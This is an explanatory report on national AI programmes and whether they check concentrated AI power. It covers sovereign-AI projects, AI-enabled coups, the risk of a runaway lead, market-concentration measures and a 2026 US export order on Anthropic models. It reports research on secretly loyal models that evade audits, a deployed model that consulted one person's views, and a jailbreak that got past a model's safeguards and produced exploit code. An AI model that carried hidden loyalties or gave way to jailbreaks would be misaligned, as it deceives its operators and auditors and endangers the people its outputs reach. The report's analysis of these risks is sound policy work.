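# National AI models as a counterweight to concentrated AI power

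## National AI models and who leads the field today

A national AI effort is a programme in which a state owns, funds or selects a developer to build large AI models under its own jurisdiction. South Korea, Saudi Arabia, France and Switzerland all run such programmes, in very different ways. Nearly all of these programmes are young. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026.

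Some governments start these projects to keep defence and intelligence data at home, some to gain jobs and investment, and some to get AI systems that handle their own languages well. Many also worry about depending on a few American and Chinese companies for a technology that their economies will soon need. That worry grew in June 2026, when an American export order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all users worldwide.

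### How a large model is built and run

A large language model takes in text and generates more text one fragment, or token, at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set through training. They start with random values and run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the average of −log *p*, which is large when the model gave the right token a low probability. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming skill.

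That long first stage is called pretraining. Post-training then uses smaller sets of example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scores well. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions, or an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer.

Training a national AI model takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. A government-supported consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom built A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion weights that is not considered one of the world's best. According to the project list in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the consortium assembled about 10 trillion tokens of text and computer code and pretrained the model in about 73 days, starting on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and ending on 1,536. That is roughly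 75,000 to 112,000 chip-days.

Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute for every answer. At one byte per weight, A.X K1 takes up 519 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds about 140, so an operator needs at least four of them just to load the model. Only 33 billion of the weights are active for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. A country can therefore have enough compute to use a large model but far too little to train one.

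Developers release models in two main ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface. It sets the price and the rules, and it can cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. SK Telecom released A.X K1 this way, under a licence that allows free commercial use. Many developers that publish weights keep their training data and code private.

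Open weights also let governments build a "national" model by fine-tuning a foreign one, which means continuing its training on local text for a small fraction of the original cost. CNAS counted about 63 government-backed model projects as of June 2026, only 21 of which had trained a model from scratch. Of the 25 projects that named the model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta.

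### The frontier and who is on it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is relative, so a model can lose this status without changing. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University made this point about his government's plans, saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

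In early December 2026 the strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in November. All three are closed models from American developers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of access to frontier AI, also places Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, in this group. The leading Chinese developers, among them Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of many of their models. The largest of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, more than five times as many as A.X K1 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that Chinese models hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models.

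The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the compute for frontier AI, according to a widely cited estimate. CNAS took the figure from the research group Epoch AI, which published it in June 2025, before much of the recent building boom. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, breaks it down as roughly 75 percent in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere, mostly in Europe. These shares are based on where the machines are, not on who owns them or who made the chips. CNAS found Nvidia chips in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that other governments are backing.

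Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the April 2026 edition of the CNAS index, write that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China. CNAS softened this in its August update, which attributes "virtually all" of the top-ranked models to American and Chinese companies. The update relies on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These votes reflect people's preferences in chat more than a model's capabilities, and one company can fill several places with versions of the same model. Neither weakness changes the broad picture much, because no rival from a third country ranks just below the top models.

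Writers on AI use the term "middle powers" for countries that have real economic or technical weight but host no frontier AI developer. In practice, this means every significant country except the United States and China. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, makes the same division in a table that labels those two "AI superpowers". The table uses a 2024 ranking of 83 countries by AI capacity, in which Singapore came third, the United Kingdom fourth and South Korea sixth. The United Kingdom is a slightly awkward case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent company.

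### Four forms of national effort

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres, models and AI products. The company has expanded from an Arabic model called ALLaM into chat and business software, and is preparing a stock-market listing (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026). The state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of HUMAIN on 1 November 2026, leaving the fund with 51 percent (Blake, *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Later that month, HUMAIN's chief executive announced that the company would release its range of AI products in December (Alhamawi, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, 2026).

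Saudi Arabia owns HUMAIN but has not built everything at home. In September the company presented humain-m3, which it called a frontier Arabic model. The Chinese developer MiniMax built the model on commission, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). HUMAIN's other partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the MiniMax deal as a sign that the kingdom is working with both superpowers.

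In June 2025, South Korea began a state-funded contest among private firms to build a national foundation model (a large general-purpose model). The science ministry chose five teams, promised them support, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain. The ministry will pick two finalists in February 2027, and each will get to use 1,000 advanced chips for the year.

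A contest makes the state the judge, and its judging has been disputed. The start-up Motif Technologies scored highest of all participants on an international benchmark, yet the ministry ranked it last overall and dropped it in August 2026. Motif filed an objection, as Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry defended its weighting, which also gave marks for usability.

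Officials have since concluded that the contest alone will not get them to the frontier. They were reacting in particular to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes a separate programme with 4.7 trillion won of state money, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The state would invest the money as equity, possibly through a special company that brings the top developers together, which would move South Korea some way towards the Saudi form. The programme's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Teams under SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will also launch free AI services for the public on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised quality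 on a par with global companies' services, though the government conceded in the autumn that its original target had become harder to reach.

Some governments favour a private champion, backing it with money, contracts or diplomacy while leaving its owners in charge. France's support for Mistral AI is the usual example. CSET lists Mistral among the French models the government has supported and describes the aim as a "third way" between American and Chinese technology. In November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron called for a European preference in public procurement, which would favour companies like Mistral. Mistral is also building data centres in Europe with Nvidia. Other governments have built on Mistral's models, which CNAS found were tied with Google's Gemma by mid-2026 as the second most common base for national models, behind Llama.

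Canada's Cohere is in a similar position. Its partnership with HUMAIN, announced during Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Saudi Arabia in July, gave it access to a large block of Saudi computing power (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure*, 2026). Canada's AI champion now depends in part on a state company from another middle power.

Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch. It performs well below frontier models, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned version did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A government office that cannot send its files to a foreign server may reasonably prefer a weaker model that it controls.

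### What "sovereign AI" means

Officials and companies usually describe such efforts as "sovereign AI". The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) acknowledges that there is no global consensus on what the term means. In its narrowest sense, it means storing data in a required location. Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud" comes with a promise that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it on Nvidia chips. In its broadest sense, it means self-sufficiency across the whole "stack", the layers of energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications that an AI service needs.

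Most uses fall somewhere in between, and CSET complains that policymakers have no vocabulary for this "partial sovereignty". Song and colleagues would drop self-sufficiency from the definition and treat sovereignty as a state's ability to make deliberate choices about AI, including the choice to rely on others. That definition is realistic, but a country could buy everything from abroad and still meet it. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study of India and the United Arab Emirates, Joshi (2026) concludes that complete sovereignty is out of reach for most nations, but does not think this forces them to depend on Washington or Beijing.

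The number of national AI projects depends on how loosely the term is defined. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes any project in which a government puts real resources into domestic compute, models or data for a stated national interest. A model project with a published budget needs only $250,000 of public money to qualify, and adapting another developer's model counts. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the 184 projects and models only 32 percent. The number of national efforts with a developer building large models is therefore much smaller than headlines about sovereign AI suggest, and fewer still train their own.

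In September 2026 Bae warned that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could grow far wider, and argued that South Korea therefore had to pursue the frontier. Supporters of national efforts hope that capable developers under many governments will leave less power in the hands of any one company or superpower. But many of these efforts run on American chips and start from American or Chinese models, so they may shift power less than one would expect from their budgets. Each new developer could also lose control of a dangerous system or let others misuse it.

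## Concentrated AI power and what counts as a check on it

Governments worry about how the few companies at the AI frontier, or the states with authority over them, could use that position. Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can impose their will through AI and others can no longer stop or replace them. The second condition matters more, because many companies and governments already impose their will on people, but courts, voters, rivals and striking workers can still push back.

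Definitions of extreme power concentration differ in scope. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions: AI lets a single actor or small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, sets a higher threshold, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that definition, even a coup in the most powerful country would be only a step toward extreme concentration, because no single government now makes all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs's broader definition also covers a country whose rulers nobody can remove, or a group of countries that cannot refuse a foreign supplier's terms, and national AI efforts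 might plausibly affect those cases.

### Market share, capability leads and access

People also use "concentration" to mean a high market share, a lead in capability, or control over who may use a model. Each can occur without the others, and none necessarily makes anyone impossible to stop.

Wide use of a company's models does not necessarily give the company much power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, but those customers could still switch among the three. Meta's Llama is a clearer example. More national models are built on Llama than on any other model, yet it is less capable than the leading models, and Meta cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

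A developer could have a capability lead without the other two advantages. If it trained the best model in the world and published the weights the same day, it would for some months know how to do something its rivals could not. But it would start with no customers and could not stop anyone from using the model.

An institution can control access to AI without having a lead in developing it. The Swiss canton of Ticino decides which officials may use its translation model, which it built on Apertus, a model much weaker than the leading ones. The American government exercised the same kind of control on a far larger scale with its June 2026 export order, which covered two Anthropic models it had neither built nor bought.

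Finally, a ruler could download a two-year-old open-weight model and use it to read every citizen's messages until no opposition could organise. The ruler would have no lead in AI, no market share and no way to stop others from running the same model. Power would still be concentrated, because the ruler would command the police and the citizens would have lost the means to remove him.

These advantages can turn into power. When three suppliers serve most businesses, a single failure or decision affects many companies at once. But the step from advantage to power has to be explained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from unequal access to AI has to show how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

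### How AI could remove the restraints on rulers

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak or delay, and workers can strike. Other large undertakings need people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon employs about 1.5 million, and their leaders have had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. Earlier inventions shifted power between groups, as when the printing press helped city merchants at the expense of the church. But each invention automated only some kinds of work, so the groups that gained power still depended on other people.

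In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would let a small group seize a state without winning over the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. They name three things that would make this more likely. AI systems in the army and government could be loyal to one leader, they could have loyalties that nobody has detected, or a few people could have sole access to the systems best at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

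A head of state could openly commission military AI systems that obey his or her orders in all circumstances, even illegal ones. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because enough officers and officials would refuse to take part. That protection is lost if machines do their jobs. A small force can be enough. Hadshar points to coups in which a few battalions took power because the rest of the army stayed out of it.

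The same reasoning applies to tax revenue. Democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay most of the taxes and can stop working. If a few AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would weaken even if elections continued. All of this depends on how much work armies and ministries hand over to AI. Hadshar hopes they will be cautious, but warns that rivalry between great powers could push them to move too fast.

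Hidden loyalties would make the problem harder to see. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models so that audits that look only at the models' answers miss them. The paper also cites a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Because that case was discovered, it is weak evidence about how well a careful developer could hide a loyalty. The larger worry is that a secretly loyal model that helps to train its successors could pass the loyalty on, and a government that fine-tunes a foreign model has no easy way to know whether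 that model has a hidden loyalty.

### From a lead to a world government

The most far-reaching version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people across all kinds of intellectual work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if no one planned it.

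By default, an AGI project's governing board would decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and would therefore also control whatever the AGI builds. If the AGI does AI research well, each generation of systems builds a better one more quickly, a loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. The project could then have systems far beyond human ability while everyone else was still at the old level. This might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. It could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. It might choose to give power back, but others could not make it do so.

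A temporary lead could also become lasting in less dramatic ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought publication, mentions that a leader could file patents on an unprecedented scale or use a brief period of influence to write regulations in its own favour. Three of these works come from Forethought, and Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the agreement among these four works counts as only one line of argument.

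Forethought attaches large caveats to its note, which is unfinished work on a question its author does not plan to pursue. The note assumes that developers can make AGI reliably follow their wishes. It also treats a private company as the least likely candidate, because the company's own government has far more force and could take it over. If a government led the project, other countries might threaten war, or cut off components for chipmaking, until they got access to the model's weights. The outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how little it needs from outsiders, all of which are unknown.

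### Would a lead last?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being first is enough to dominate rivals. If AI passes through numbered levels of capability, the owner of level 20 is not guaranteed to be able to dominate the owner of level 19. The leader might need to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15, especially since military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build.

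They then give reasons why so large a gap may never open. Extra compute and data seem to bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more of both for each advance than its followers do. Followers can also train on the leader's answers (distillation) or steal its model weights. Observers generally rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop a determined state. A rival that feared domination could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion fast enough to create a huge gap would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no human group would dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that these reasons aren't conclusive, since AI might also improve the leader's defences.

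Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Two specialists interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez argued that even if AI made a first strike 95 percent effective, launching one would still be an enormous gamble, because the surviving weapons could destroy cities. They thought the most plausible way around this was to launch cyberattacks on the networks that link leaders to their weapons, and they agreed that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods.

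Recent history favours the sceptics up to a point. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet did not gain a durable lead in capability. But the reason for the quick catching up matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances at its own speed *a* plus a term *δG*, where *G* is the gap and *δ* measures how readily the leader's methods spread. If the leader halts, the follower needs a time of (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *u*) to draw level, where *u* is *δG*₀/*a*, the initial speed from diffusion divided by the follower's own speed. Dividing this by the follower's lag before the halt gives

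(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

which is always greater than one, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The paper takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve. For a six-month lead the ratio is two, so *u* is about four, and copying supplies roughly four-fifths of the follower's initial speed. (The paper's fuller calibration gives a different share, because the follower's own progress changes along the way.) A leader that kept its best models and methods to itself might therefore hold on to its lead much longer than the record so far would suggest.

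*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), simulates when a lead in AI fades and when it compounds. The model has two economies with gaps in AI quality, deployment and hardware. Copying narrows the gaps, while better AI, wider use and reinvested income can widen them. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random settings and a head start of 3 to 24 months for the leader. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, and 96 percent of these runs involved an intelligence explosion. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the two economies converged.

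These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the setting that determines whether a technology lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew its values evenly between −0.30 and +0.50, so about five runs in eight had a self-reinforcing lead built in. The results about timing are more useful. Sytsma also let the other side impose strong restrictions on the leader's chips and expansion once the leader was five times richer. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the extreme runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. If leads do reinforce themselves, countries need their means of resistance in place early.

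### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent source on how seriously specialists take power concentration compared with other dangers. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the risks within their expertise. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

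The experts did this for two futures, one in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks and one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

| Average answer | Power centralization | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new measures (95% interval) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, pragmatic measures | 11% | 12% |
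| Severity with no new measures, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Share of all experts naming it among their top three concerns | 23.5% | 21.6% |

The experts saw little difference between the two risks, and the intervals overlap heavily. This matters for national AI efforts because another capable developer might reduce the risk in the first column while increasing the risk in the second. Pragmatic measures helped somewhat less against power centralization, which one participant called "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

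Saeri and colleagues defined power centralization to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality, so the 18 percent estimate covers more than a coup or a world government. A loss of $100 billion is also a low threshold compared with either of those. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled general forecasters do.

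### Four powers and three conditions

A check is an independent actor's ability to refuse, replace, expose or penalize whoever holds power. Refusing means continuing to function without doing what the power holder wants, like a soldier who will not fire or a ministry that can turn down a supplier's terms. Replacing means substituting another person, group or system for the power holder, for example by voting out a government or switching to another AI provider. Exposing means finding out what the power holder is hiding and making it public, for instance by testing a model for secret loyalties. Courts, regulators and suppliers can penalize a power holder through fines, sanctions or withheld goods.

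Whoever has one of these powers must also be independent of the party it checks, capable enough to use the power, and willing to use it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a failure of independence in the United States, where the only agencies in a position to monitor government AI for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch. That branch has great leverage over the developers and a motive to plant such loyalties itself. An auditor lacks capability if its tools are too weak to find what a stronger model conceals. In the coups where a few battalions won, the other units could have fought but were unwilling to.

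National models seem like a natural check on concentrated AI power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens have AI of their own and do not depend entirely on companies. But many national efforts rely on foreign suppliers. For example, a ministry might own the weights of a national model and run it on Nvidia chips in an American cloud company's data centre.

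The ministry has a real check on a foreign developer that raises its prices or withdraws its model, because it can refuse the terms and switch to its own model for every task that model does well enough. This would do the developer little harm, since it would lose only one customer. Whether the ministry can expose anything depends on how its model compares with the developer's.

A national model mostly fails as a check on the cloud company that hosts it, because the company can turn the machines off even if a rule keeps the data inside the country. The ministry could keep a copy of the weights, but it would need other machines to run them. Since a model like South Korea's A.X K1 fits on a handful of chips, a small reserve at home could keep a few offices running, though not a whole country. Finding another host may also be difficult. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google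 control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and Google is also a frontier developer.

Losing access to Nvidia's chips would take effect more slowly. Chips already in the data centre would normally keep running after a sales ban, so the ministry could use its model for years, but it would lose the ability to replace broken chips or train a successor. Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, so there are few alternatives.

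The American government has authority over both the cloud company and the chipmaker, so this model is a weaker check on it than on any other outside power. The ministry could still publish what it learned from testing American models, but it could not count on its own model to keep working during a dispute with the United States.

The case for a national AI model as a counterweight concerns power abroad. The model gives citizens no check on the government that owns it, and moving it to a domestic data centre with domestic chips would tighten that government's control.

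## One dominant company or one dominant state

A French hospital that uses an American AI model depends on both the company that sells the model and the US government, which has authority over that company. The company can raise the price or change the conditions, and the government can forbid the sale. A national AI effort might protect the hospital against either, but measures that work well against one often do little against the other.

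### How one company could come to dominate

AI developers gain from size because they pay for training once, however many customers they serve. If two developers each spend $1 billion training equally good models, one with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover that cost, while one with a million customers needs $1,000 from each. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one, or charge the same price and spend the extra money on its next model. That model will also cost more to develop. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, or 8 to 43 over three years.

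Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, cites work by Korinek and Vipra, who found that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for large models towards concentration. (Economies of scope are savings from using the same chips, data and staff for several products.)

Ties to cloud companies add to this. Developers rent much of their compute from a few cloud companies, which also invest in them and resell their models. Amazon, for instance, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. A newcomer may therefore have to rent machines from a company with a stake in a rival. Akimitsu notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has examined how such partnerships affect access to compute.

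A developer that customers cannot easily leave can also dictate terms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customers' data, a change it admitted had real drawbacks with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also sent certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Anthropic had safety reasons for both rules, but customers had little say in them.

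A rival or public model limits what the dominant company can demand, even if few people switch to it. Suppose a task is worth *v*₁ to a customer when the dominant company's model does it and *v*₂ when the alternative does it, and that the alternative costs *c*. The customer will pay the dominant company a price *p* only if *v*₁ − *p* is at least *v*₂ − *c*, so the highest price it can charge is

*p* = *c* + (*v*₁ − *v*₂).

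If a translation is worth $10 from the best model and $9 from a public model that costs $1, the dominant company can charge at most $2. Without the public model, it could charge up to $10. Unwelcome conditions such as data retention act like a higher price, so the public model limits those too. The maximum price rises with the quality gap between the models, so customers get the least protection on tasks that only the best models can do.

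Many customers seem willing to choose cheaper Chinese models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, against 33 percent for American models. OpenRouter's users can switch between models unusually easily, so businesses as a whole probably use Chinese models less.

### Counting developers and counting countries

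Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

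Akimitsu applied the index to releases of frontier models recorded by Epoch AI, grouping them by developer and then by the developer's nationality. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models (48.2 percent) and American organisations released 68 (41.5 percent). The squares of these shares, 2,320 and 1,719, add up to about 4,040. The remaining 17 models could add at most 108 points, if they all came from one country.

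| What is counted | Index | Equal-sized players with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| OpenRouter use in July 2026, by developer | 1,149 | 9 |
| Releases in 2023, by nationality | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Releases in 2025, by nationality (worked above) | about 4,040 | 2.5 |
| Releases in 2026 up to July, by nationality | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| OpenRouter use in July 2026, by nationality (from the 66 and 33 percent shares) | about 5,445 | 1.8 |

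By these figures, no company comes close to dominating, but two countries account for nearly the whole field. Dependence on one or two states therefore already exists, while dominance by one company is mostly a worry about the future, when economies of scale may have driven out smaller developers.

Because Akimitsu counts releases, a minor model that few people use adds as much to the index as Fable 5. The sample of 164 models in one year is also far wider than the handful that lead at any moment, which helps explain why developers look so scattered. China comes out ahead of the United States by this count, although the strongest models are American. The United States is far ahead in compute. The Tony Blair Institute's rough figures of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China produce an index of about 5,850.

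The increase since 2025 is also based on very few models. In the part of 2026 that Akimitsu covers, 23 came out, and he calls the figure provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give an index of exactly 5,539. If one of the first country's models had come from the second instead, the index would be about 5,200.

### Why several American suppliers count as one

An index of market shares also doesn't measure who can give orders to whom. A government has jurisdiction over the companies on its territory, so it can tell them whom to serve and punish them if they disobey. A ministry outside the US with contracts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can move its work if one of them raises its price. But all three must obey the US Commerce Department, so the extra contracts don't protect the ministry against a US government decision.

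Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite its alliance with the United States, because no American promise could rule out a cut-off. Until June 2026, the risk of losing access to AI in the same way was hypothetical.

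### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order did not require developers to get a licence. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

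Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed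 available.

The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, and pointed to £1.6 billion in spending on sovereign AI. British users lost access despite this close cooperation on testing. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, argued that the country needed its own advanced AI tools.

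France was hosting the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains that week. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models but criticised a "strictly nationalist" reaction, WOKV reported. He also warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that on 17 June he discussed with G7 leaders and the heads of the AI companies whether allies could get the models through "trusted partners".

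Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to build and diversify. Some members of the European Parliament were much harsher. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, Christophe Grudler of France accused the United States of holding a kill switch over essential technologies, and Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands said that Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization". The security executive Alex Stamos said companies were also signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models.

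On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "certain trusted partners" from the ban, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the original ban had also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. On the same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The government had approved those partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, so a customer that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have needed government approval to use the new models at first.

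The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend it to partners in other countries, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

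### A switch over allies, or the wrong legal tool?

Grudler and others read the episode as proof that Washington has a kill switch over its allies and is willing to use it. But Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a reasonable or misguided response to a cybersecurity problem, but nobody should take it for a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally.

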